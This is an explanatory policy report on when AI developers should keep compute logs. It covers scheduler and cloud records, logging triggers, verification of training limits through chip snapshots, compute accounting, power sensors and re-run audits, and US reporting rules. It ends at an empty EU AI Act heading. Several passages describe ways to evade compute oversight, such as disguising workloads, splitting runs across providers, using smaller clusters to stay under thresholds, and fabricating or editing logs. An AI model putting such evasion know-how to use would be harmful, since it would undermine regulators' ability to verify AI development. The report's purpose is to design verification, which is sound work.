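# When AI developers should log their compute use: verification, transparency and checks on lab leaders

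## What a compute log records and what can trigger the duty to keep one

AI developers train and run their models on many specialised chips. Compute is the processing work these chips do, or their capacity to do it. A compute log is an itemised record of how a developer used its compute: which task ran, for whom, on which chips, for how long and with which model. Data-centre operators already keep partial logs for their own engineers and accountants. The policy question is when governments should require AI developers to keep fuller logs, and whether checking compliance with some other rule is the only good reason to require them.

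The number of jobs a lab runs makes it harder to decide what it must log. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters (groups of linked computers) at Meta, one with about 16,000 chips and one with about 8,000. Staff submitted an average of 7,200 jobs a day to the larger and 4,400 to the smaller. *BootSeer* (2025) reports over 28,000 jobs in one week on a single cluster at a large organisation. A lab under a logging duty has to know which of these jobs it must record, from what date, and who may read the entries.

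### Units, and one conversion

A workload is one job run on a set of chips, such as a training run, an experiment or inference (serving a finished model to users). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, typically a multiplication or an addition, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so GPU-hours measure how long the chips were occupied but not how much work they did.

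Because chips differ widely in speed, totals also need a common unit. One such unit, the H100-equivalent, expresses any mix of chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, converts each chip by dividing its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. According to figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips counts as about two thirds of an H100, and one of Nvidia's GB200 chips as about two and a half.

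Getting from FLOP to GPU-hours takes two numbers, the chip's rated speed and the fraction of it that a run achieves. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs fall short of that, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a run achieves 40%. Each chip then does 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, and a run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that several laws use as a threshold, works out as follows:

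10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million GPU-hours ≈ 29 days on 100,000 chips.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. At 30% of rated speed, the same run takes about 93 million GPU-hours and 39 days. If engineers train in 8-bit arithmetic and still achieve 40% of rated speed, it takes about 35 million GPU-hours and 15 days. A log that holds only GPU-hours therefore leaves the size of a run uncertain by a factor of two or three, and applying a duty defined in FLOP also requires the number format and the achieved speed. Operators may not have the achieved speed readily available. Kokolis and colleagues left it out of their study because it is difficult to apply across an entire cluster. The cluster utilisation they report, 83% and 85%, measures how full the clusters were, and a full cluster can still run at well under half its rated speed.

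### What schedulers and cloud bills already record

On a shared cluster, a program called a scheduler queues jobs and assigns them to machines. Meta's two clusters use Slurm, a widely used scheduler. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for Slurm's accounting data, lists what Slurm can keep for each job: the user, the account, the job's name, the machines, the allocated resources, the start and end times, the energy consumed and several dozen technical measures. These records are enough to calculate GPU-hours by person or team, but they have no field for the model or the purpose of the work. Slurm stores a job's script only if an administrator has enabled this, and administrators can alter some fields, such as the comment, after the job has finished.

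Cloud bills have a similar gap. *Line item details*, the reference page for AWS usage reports, describes columns for the account, the type and amount of usage, the start and end times, the cost, and an optional identifier for the individual machine. None of the line-item columns identifies the AI model or the reason for running it.

*OmniPilot* (2026) concluded that scheduler data show how a job occupied a chip but not what software ran on it. Its researchers wanted to predict how fast language models would run on a shared cluster, and they hoped to learn from the scheduler's history of every user's jobs. Of 500,000 jobs, they could identify only 903 as likely uses of vLLM, a common tool for serving models, though the true number may be far higher. Reading the job scripts might have told them more, but they declined to for privacy reasons.

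Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, are more hopeful about what operators can infer. They surveyed the data that compute providers (firms that supply computing power to others, or to their own AI divisions) routinely collect. Providers hold customer details, the hardware and hours that a customer used, and cluster-level measures such as power draw and traffic between machines. Some also collect readings from individual chips. By design, they typically cannot inspect a customer's code, data or training settings. Heim and colleagues think the existing data are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate the compute each used, though a customer could disguise a workload by accepting worse performance. A provider currently cannot establish which model ran, or on what data, without looking inside the workload. Reuel, Bucknall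 and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, still list classifying and verifying workloads as unsolved problems, so it seems safer to use power and traffic data to check a declared log than to replace one.

Another mismatch is that a regulator cares about whole training runs, while a scheduler's job may be only part of one. Kokolis and colleagues note that a run lasting weeks may consist of many jobs, because failures and other users' higher-priority jobs can interrupt it. Meta's clusters also cap each job at seven days, so the 29-day run above would appear there as at least five jobs, which someone would have to link.

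A log built for oversight would therefore add fields to the scheduler's records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, would have companies label each entry with the kind of workload, the user, the chip type and the GPU-hours. Depending on the kind of workload, they would also identify the model, the code or the data. One entry in the paper's mock-up shows a research job by a user called "mchen" that used 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips, and includes the names of the training script and the dataset.

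### Keeping, reporting and publishing

A duty to keep a log does not by itself give anyone outside the company a right to see it. Heim and colleagues deliberately separate the two, arguing that in many cases a provider should keep its records and hand them over only when existing law requires it, for instance under a warrant or after a violation. For a very large training run, however, regulators might want a report without having to ask. Banks and telephone companies already have to keep records that investigators may later need.

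Publishing is a third act and usually involves far less detail. An allocation disclosure is a published summary of how a developer divided its compute among purposes. In Dean and Larsen's example, research to improve capabilities takes 64%, serving customers 19% and idle chips 7%. They suggest a new disclosure every two weeks, with a third-party auditor checking it against the underlying entries, which the public would not see.

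In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) considers verified records necessary and public disclosure desirable but less needed. That ranking makes sense for enforcing a rule, which an auditor or regulator can do in private, but it is harder to defend if the aim is to let the public see where AI capacity is accumulating.

Logging, reporting and publishing compute use raise different objections. Keeping a log takes engineering time and creates a sensitive database that someone could steal. Reporting exposes commercial secrets to officials, and publishing how a lab divides its compute gives competitors a view of its strategy. Privacy is a concern at every stage if entries include user names or transcripts, and Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware built to monitor the largest AI projects could also be used to surveil people who use the same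 chips legitimately. Another question is whether the numbers would mean anything. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can check today or in the near future.

### Conditions that could start the duty

A logging trigger is the condition that starts a duty to keep or report a compute log. Proposals and existing rules suggest seven kinds. Examples without a named source are hypothetical.

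| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Size of a training run | A developer must log any run that will exceed 10^26 FLOP. |
| Size of a chip cluster | EU rules make data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT capacity report their energy performance, as Heim and colleagues note; a logging rule could use a similar cut-off. |
| Company revenue | The duty binds every AI developer with yearly sales above $500 million. |
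| Capability, or degree of research automation | Logging starts once AI systems do a set share of a lab's research. |
| Internal use of an unreleased model | Logging starts on the day staff begin to work with a model that the public cannot use. |
| An incident | After a serious security breach, a lab must hand over its records for the preceding three months. |
| A fixed date | Every frontier developer keeps a log from 1 January, whatever it is doing. |

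The size of a training run is an attractive trigger because it roughly tracks capability and a lab can forecast it before the run begins. However, large training runs account for only a small part of a lab's compute use. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research and development spending on compute at three companies, OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Epoch AI also puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A run of 69 million GPU-hours, the figure from the conversion above, would use about half of one percent of what a fleet of that size can supply in a year. On Meta's research clusters, jobs on 4,000 chips were under 1% of all jobs and used only 12% of the chip time.

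The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* argues that training thresholds may become less useful for triggering scrutiny as models gain more of their performance from computation at the time of use. Using a threshold to trigger a logging duty is also circular, because a lab must already have logged a run's many jobs to know that their total has passed 10^26 FLOP. The lab also needs a method for adding them up, and no standard method yet settles which activities count.

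Cluster size and revenue are easier to establish, and they change slowly, so a company knows in advance whether the duty applies. But a cluster-size trigger can miss a developer that spreads its work over several cloud providers, none of which sees all of it, and a revenue trigger misses a lab that has rich investors but no product and therefore no revenue.

Triggers tied to capability or internal use track the danger more closely. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that governments should specify in advance the level at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and intervene in how a company allocates its resources only above that level. They would also give government and the public more visibility into such research while the risks remain uncertain. Outsiders have little data for measuring that level until they can see inside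 the lab, which is an argument for requiring records before imposing restrictions.

Lifland distinguishes conditional from unconditional measures for slowing AI development. A conditional measure applies only while some test is met, so it may cover one company but not another, or the same company only some of the time. A log kept on those terms would have gaps, and an auditor could not compare a suspicious month with an ordinary one. The problem is worst with an incident trigger, because the log would lack the entries investigators most need, those from before the incident. Heim and colleagues say that developers may not keep adequate records unless a law requires it. Incidents and capability thresholds therefore look more useful as triggers for *reporting* a log than for starting one.

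Starting the duty on a fixed date avoids the gaps. In a companion post, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research that would start in January 2027 without depending on a capability test. A law with a fixed start date would still need a criterion such as revenue or cluster size to determine whom the duty binds.

### Three purposes, and what each needs from a log

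The most familiar reason to require a compute log is to verify a rule, such as a limit on the share of compute that goes to research. An auditor needs the type and size of every large workload, plus some assurance that nothing is missing. Compute accounting provides this assurance by checking that declared workloads add up to nearly all the compute a developer has. Lifland argues that auditors also need this information to verify rules that don't mention compute. If a law made companies wait before using a new model internally, an auditor would have to confirm that no internal workload was running it, including on undeclared chips. Auditors have little need for the names of individual users when verifying such rules.

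A second purpose is to show concentration of power, or who is accumulating the capacity to build and run the strongest systems. This requires a public total for each company, in a common unit such as H100-equivalents and covering the same dates. Even rough annual totals would help a good deal if every large developer published them. Individual entries are almost irrelevant for this purpose, and a perfect log kept in one lab's archive would contribute nothing.

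The third purpose is to check a lab's own leaders, who might use a frontier model for their own ends. This can take very little compute. Ten servers with eight chips each, running a model for a month, use 57,600 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 run. That would round to zero in a published table of percentages. A useful log would have to show who used which model, with what permission, and perhaps what they asked it to do. It would also need protection from the people it covers. Heim and colleagues insist that record-keeping duties should apply to companies that run their own data centres as well as those that rent. But in a company that runs its own, the record keeper works for the people under scrutiny, who could order an administrator with editing rights to change the entries.

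## Logging to verify limits on training

The original argument for detailed compute logs was that a limit on training is worth little unless someone can check it. A government that caps the size of training runs, or agrees on a cap with a rival, wants evidence that nobody is exceeding it. A permitted run looks the same as a forbidden one from outside a data centre, because both use the same chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out in some detail which records would tell them apart, using nuclear inspection as a precedent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to establish how a country uses them.

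### Shavit's design

To create the log, firmware (low-level control software) on each chip would briefly pause the chip at random moments and copy the model weights in its memory to the developer's own storage. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has too many to fit on one chip, so each copy would contain only a slice of them. The firmware would also compute a hash of each copy, a short string that works as a fingerprint because any change to the slice produces a different hash. The hash would stay on the chip or go to a server that the inspectors trust, so the inspectors could rely on the hashes without holding the weights.

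An inspector cannot tell from a hash how large the run was. To show that, the developer would keep what Shavit calls a training transcript: the settings of the run, the training data in the order used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals. The settings and data almost entirely determine the values in a slice, which number in the millions or more, so it should be very hard to find a false transcript that leads to the same slice. An inspector can use the true transcript to calculate the total FLOP and, if the rule requires it, examine the data or test the finished model. The developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript, then open the transcript itself inside a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides have vetted and that has no connection to outside networks.

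This duty applies to many more runs than the large ones it is meant to limit. An inspector who finds a slice from a small, lawful experiment can't confirm its size without seeing the experiment's transcript. Shavit therefore requires transcripts for every run that turns up on an inspected chip, and the developer doesn't know in advance which chips will be inspected. If developers had to log only runs that reached the training limit, inspectors would lack the records they need to rule chips out.

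Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location, checking serial numbers, reading the stored hashes and looking for signs of tampering. Shavit assumes that a determined state can defeat a chip's security features if it has physical access to the chip, but that most such attacks leave physical damage. Inspectors also need a complete list of chips to draw a fair sample, so he would have governments track each chip from the factory to its owner. He thought this feasible because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023.

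The number of inspections depends on how much of the fleet a forbidden run occupies. Take a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and a run that reaches twice that size. Only the half beyond the limit can incriminate anyone, since a snapshot from the first half is also consistent with a lawful run. Spread over a year, that second half would occupy about 4,030 H100s at full rated speed, or 4% of a fleet of 100,000. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.8% chance of exposing the run, and about 60 inspections over the year give a 90% chance of finding it:

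1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 0.9

For a limit the size of GPT-3's training run (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP), the same fleet would need about 24,300 inspections a year, so sampling is practical only for limits near the frontier.

### Moving the evidence off the chip

Shavit's plan depends on chips that can keep a reliable record, and he acknowledged that owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary features. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more doubtful about relying on the chips at all. They cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024, and estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

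They would instead gather much of the evidence with separate equipment that technicians could fit to existing data centres. Network taps would record data passing between machines, and sensors would measure physical quantities such as power draw. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, which need no new hardware. A large secret project would have to keep many people quiet; OpenAI, for example, credited 287 contributors to GPT-4. These methods would become less effective if AI systems took over more of the staff's work.

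They also extend the subject from training to inference, and limit it to activity that uses thousands of chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspection of a data centre, can often make up for the lack of ideal technology. This point matters more for national law, because a government can usually demand that access from a company on its own territory, and it can punish false log entries. Both are much harder between rival states.

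### Was there room for a hidden run?

Compute accounting checks whether a developer had enough spare capacity for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that keeps a registry of its chips' activities, lets a verifier confirm the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This works because a large run needs many chip-hours, so it couldn't have happened if confirmed workloads used nearly all the available chip-hours.

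The total has to come from somewhere other than the developer's log. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the servers, which show when chips were active and so give a count of active chip-hours. On the other side of the sum are the declared workloads. An auditor can calculate a workload's FLOP from the design of the model and the amount of data it processed, then convert the result into time:

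chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per hour × fraction of rated speed achieved)

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse. Cloud providers would estimate each customer's total FLOP from the chips and hours in their allocation logs and billing records.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and the meters show all of them active for 90 days, a total of 216 million chip-hours. At full rated speed, each chip can do 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The developer declares three groups of workloads:

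| Declared workload | FLOP | Assumed fraction of rated speed | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 1.5 × 10^26 | 40% | 104.2 million |
| Experiments | 4 × 10^25 | 40% | 27.8 million |
| Serving customers | 5 × 10^25 | 20% | 69.4 million |
| Total | 2.4 × 10^26 | | 201.4 million |

The declarations account for 93% of the chip-hours and leave 14.6 million unexplained. At 40% of rated speed, those could supply 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours, so it can't have taken place in that quarter, though a run a fifth of the size could have. If every quarter left as many chip-hours unexplained, five quarters would leave enough for the full 10^26. An auditor therefore has to add up the unexplained chip-hours over the longest period a run might last and compare the total with the limit, rather than rely on the percentage declared.

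The result is sensitive to the assumed speed. Baker and colleagues would have the auditor assume that the developer ran its workloads efficiently, because assuming too low a speed overestimates the hours the declared work used and leaves real capacity unmonitored. But assuming too high a speed puts honest developers under suspicion. If the auditor assumes 50% instead of 40% for training and experiments, the same declarations account for only 81% of the hours and leave 41 million unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best speed achievable in practice and giving technical help to developers who fall short of it.

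Logging suits limits on large training runs and the caps on research compute in pacing proposals. Small uses of a finished model would be too small to distinguish from the compute hours that the logs leave unexplained.

Meters can do more than count hours. Baker and colleagues describe using power readings to estimate the number of operations, or to check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared workload. Both are difficult because a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, and power doesn't track computation in any simple way. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how well power readings limit hidden computation on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. In the worst case, the readings alone were almost useless as a bound, because they could not exclude hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. Under the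 tightest conditions studied, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059 times.

### Re-running a sample

An auditor can check whether a declared workload took place as described by re-running it. Repeating an entire frontier run would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit adapted "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model. The auditor picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair into the trusted cluster, trains it on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later one. The auditor accepts differences within a set tolerance, because chips don't always do arithmetic in the same order and rounding errors build up.

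Re-running a small sample of a record's segments can be enough to detect false ones. If a record has 1,000 segments and 5% of them are false, re-running 60 gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one and uses 6% of the original compute. Sampling works less well when the false part is small, and Baker and colleagues recommend adding low-compute consistency checks on every segment.

An auditor must establish both "faithfulness", meaning that the declared workload produces the declared result, and "uniqueness", meaning that nobody could in practice have produced the declaration without doing that work. Uniqueness is much harder to show. Shavit left it as an open problem, and Baker and colleagues say that researchers have tested the available defences only to a limited extent. One defence, putting the training data in a verifiably random order, doesn't fit training in which the model generates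 its own data as it goes. Compute accounting helps somewhat, since a developer that has accounted for nearly all its compute hours has little left for fabricating records.

The technical problem of inexact results looks more manageable. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way for a trainer and an auditor to control the random variation between their chips. The auditor trains the model again. If the results differ, the trainer and auditor compare stored hashes of the weights, halving the search interval each time, until they find the step at which the runs diverged.

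Verifiers can check inference in the same way, by re-running a sample of prompts, but this requires someone to keep the prompts. Baker and colleagues estimate that this adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. Keeping prompts raises confidentiality problems because they may contain medical data or state secrets, and some AI companies let customers opt for no retention. Baker and colleagues' suggestions include keeping prompts for only a few days, exempting small customers, and storing only a random sample that the verifier selects from hashes without seeing the text.

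### Which tools exist

Chip security features are the furthest along commercially. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, and lets the chip sign a statement of which program ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University notes that Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips already offer it, and that it supports verifiable claims about low-sensitivity work at limited scale. A proof of concept in the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* used security chips to tie the inputs of a fine-tuning run to its output. The fine-tuning run, a short additional round of training, stood in for a full run. Neither confidential computing nor the proof of concept is close to providing a tamper-resistant record of 100,000 chips.

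Researchers have also tested power sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current and built a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that shared the chip's time with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip produced false alarms that often, a fleet of 100,000 would produce more than 11,000 an hour, and a full-scale system would need to combine or filter them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training from the power use of a whole simulated facility. Their method found at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them.

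Training is also easier to distinguish from other work in tests than in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Accuracy falls when an operator spreads training over several providers, and power data alone can't distinguish training from other work such as a climate simulation.

Network taps are mostly at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic for a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes recording fingerprints of a cluster's encrypted traffic. A verifier would then pick outputs at random and ask the developer to show that permitted work explains them. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest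 taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) go further in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Their proposed devices, called flexHEGs, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. These processors could combine their records to certify that a model's training stayed below a FLOP limit, without revealing the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that engineers must still solve several technical problems and that early versions may be less secure. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

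Zero-knowledge proofs would need the least trust in hardware. They prove cryptographically that a statement is true, such as "this model came from that dataset", without disclosing anything else about the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presented Kaizen, a system that produces such proofs for neural networks. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that the approach can reach frontier scale, but it is still a research programme. *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a funding appeal on Manifund, lists proofs of an upper limit on training FLOP as a first goal, with a theorist to design the protocols and a separate team to build prototypes. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes repeating computations, and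 switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

Estimates of when verification will be ready depend on which adversary the researcher has in mind. The optimistic United Nations brief lists human audits as its first method. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concerns states that distrust each other, and estimates that a system for data centres could take a few years of serious effort, including new hardware and a jointly verified data centre. Rival states have good reason not to rely on each other's logs until the hardware matures, but a national regulator doesn't have to wait for that before requiring domestic companies to keep logs.

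### Whether the records can wait

Training records can matter later even if no law limits training today, and some evidence exists only while a run is in progress. A snapshot of a chip's memory has to be taken while the weights are there, and an auditor has nothing to re-run unless someone saves the random seeds, the order of the data and the intermediate checkpoints. Shavit would also have developers commit to their settings and data by depositing a hash before training begins. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's paper, also relies on hashes recorded at the time for retrospective checks. The developer keeps the evidence, and a verifier can demand a random part of it long afterwards and use the hashes to check that it hasn't been changed.

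Training done before an agreement could matter to it because models can still be used after the agreement starts. A limit on a model's total training FLOP has to count the training it received before the limit existed. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring that any model in large-scale use have a declared training history, and a model trained before record-keeping began would have no history that anyone could check. Negotiators could exempt existing models and start from a fixed date, but they would then need a list of the exempt models and would have no reliable way to tell whether it was complete.

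Even without logs, purchase records, electricity bills and cloud invoices can give a rough total of a developer's past compute, and an auditor can calculate the FLOP behind a known model from its design and data. But nobody can reconstruct how the developer used the rest of its chip-hours. The argument for logging compute as it is used is therefore strongest for verifying that no other large run took place, and weaker for verifying claims about a known model.

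The opposing view is that logging before a rule requires it brings expense and risk without any benefit. The expense depends on what a developer keeps. Baker and colleagues use prices of $90 for a two-terabyte drive and $2 for an hour on an H100. At those prices, the drives for 1,000 two-terabyte checkpoints would cost $90,000, compared with $138 million for a frontier run of 69 million GPU-hours. Even if data-centre storage cost ten times as much as the drives, it would add less than 1% to the cost of the run. Transcripts for every experiment would cost more, and Shavit expects the total to rise in proportion to the compute a developer uses. He warns that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. The records would also be a target for thieves, and a government could misuse them.

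The claim that early records are useless is partly right. Shavit concedes that a company could not prove it had trained nothing else by publishing hashes of its transcripts. A record that nobody checked when it was made may also be worthless without anyone noticing. Kimpson found that his monitor can fail silently if the reference recording of permitted work is corrupt. A future rule may also use measures that an old log doesn't contain, although a log that includes chip types, number formats and achieved speeds would remain usable after most changes of definition.

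Old records can become more useful as verification methods improve. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely so that auditors can examine them later with better tools, which might deter cheating by a developer who expects to pass today's checks. Scher and Thiergart stress that most verification methods need years of research and that some of it must start early. That is a reason to fund the research now, but it doesn't by itself oblige developers to keep records.

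The timing argument seems to justify a fairly light duty before any limit exists. Developers would keep job records that cover all their chips, save transcripts and checkpoints for their largest runs, and regularly deposit hashes of all these records with an independent body. A deposit reveals almost nothing, costs very little, and makes later changes to the log detectable, though it can't show that the log was accurate to begin with. Requiring special hardware now would be premature because much of it still exists only as designs. There is also no good case for storing customers' prompts for years in anticipation of a treaty.

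## Laws that use training compute as a trigger

Governments have already required AI developers to report information without limiting how much they may train. Most of these requirements apply once a model's training passes a set number of FLOP. The American, European and Californian rules differ in what a developer must disclose and to whom, but none requires a continuing record of how the developer divides its compute.

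| Law | Training threshold | GPU-hours on H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | Revoked in January 2025 |
| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | In effect since January 2026 |

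The GPU-hours assume, as before, that each H100 achieves 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and from the owners of very large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to report on their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and how their models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

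Until Commerce set its own limits, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. The order did not specify a number format. Reaching 10^20 operations a second takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and about 50,000 in 8-bit. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster 8-bit format, though the owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued that the 16-bit figure applied and that the cluster was below the threshold.

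The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October, so BIS would learn of a run planned for September several months before it began. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

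BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This was a light burden. The rule was also more useful in one respect than the laws that followed, because it produced regular reports about plans as well as finished models.

However, the reports would have covered only large runs, leaving out experiments, inference and any run just below the limit. The order also counted all the operations used to train a *model*, while the proposed rule counted those in a training *run*. Suppose a lab spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's initial training and 3 × 10^25 on later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. The model has passed 10^26, but it isn't clear that any single run has, because the rule's definition of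 training covered both stages without settling whether they formed one run.

BIS settled some other counting questions. It treated a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so companies could not halve their totals by counting the pair as one. It also raised the minimum network speed in the cluster test to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. Several buildings with fast enough links could therefore have counted as one cluster.

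The rule was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for preparing industry to support national defence. According to the Federal Register notice, the Act lets the government inspect companies' premises, take sworn testimony and require companies to keep records. BIS could probably have proposed requiring compute logs under the Act, but it proposed only notices and questionnaires. It wanted to know how many companies could build advanced models, whether the models were reliable enough for military products, and whether adversaries might steal or misuse them. These aims had little to do with checking developers' internal conduct.

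The list of topics BIS could ask about was open-ended and included activities that raised national security concerns. BIS could have asked how a lab divided its chips or who had access to an unreleased model, but the lab would have had no duty to keep the records needed to answer well.

The answers would also have been confidential, because the Defense Production Act prohibited publishing them unless the President decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. Officials might have gained a fairly good idea of who was training the largest models without the public learning any of it.

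### Records kept by cloud providers

Executive Order 14110 also directed Commerce to propose duties for American cloud providers. The January 2024 proposal, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have required providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would have had to record each customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, as well as the IP addresses used to access the account and the times of access. They would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

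A provider would also have had to report a foreign customer's training run to Commerce if the resulting model might help with cyberattacks. The report would have had to identify the customer and describe the run, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The duty applied only if the provider had "knowledge" of the transaction. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included being aware that a transaction was highly probable, and that officials could infer this awareness if a provider had deliberately avoided finding out. A provider would not have had to inspect every customer's work, but it could not have ignored an obvious large run.

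The executive order's interim test required these reports only if a model needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. A customer could have avoided the report by using a smaller cluster for longer. For example, 40,000 H100s running at 40% of rated speed would complete 10^26 operations in about 72 days, and a cluster of that size falls below the threshold even in 8-bit arithmetic.

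Under the proposed rule, a provider had no further duties if a customer and all its beneficial owners (people who control it or own at least a quarter of it) were American. The rule would therefore have created no new records for examining the leaders of an American lab that rented its chips from an American provider. A lab that ran its own data centre had no outside provider to keep records. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the records to domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale, so that the government could also identify risks arising at home.

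### What remains at federal level

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalised either rule, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. That month, Commerce also adopted the 10^26 threshold in export controls. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer does not publish) trained above the threshold. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it planned to rescind this rule too and stopped enforcing it, although Pillsbury, a law firm, later noted that it was still legally in effect. Licensing the export of weights creates no record of how a company uses them at home.

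A newer federal order, Executive Order 14409, deals mainly with security. It directs agencies to coordinate their assessments of how advanced models might be used in cyber operations, and to work with companies to protect computer systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that the accord six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

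That leaves a federal investigator with little to start from. CNA, a news broadcaster, reported in September 2026 that no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and separate laws require notification of personal data breaches, but a developer that finds alarming behaviour in an internal test may not have to report it to anyone.

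### The EU AI Act

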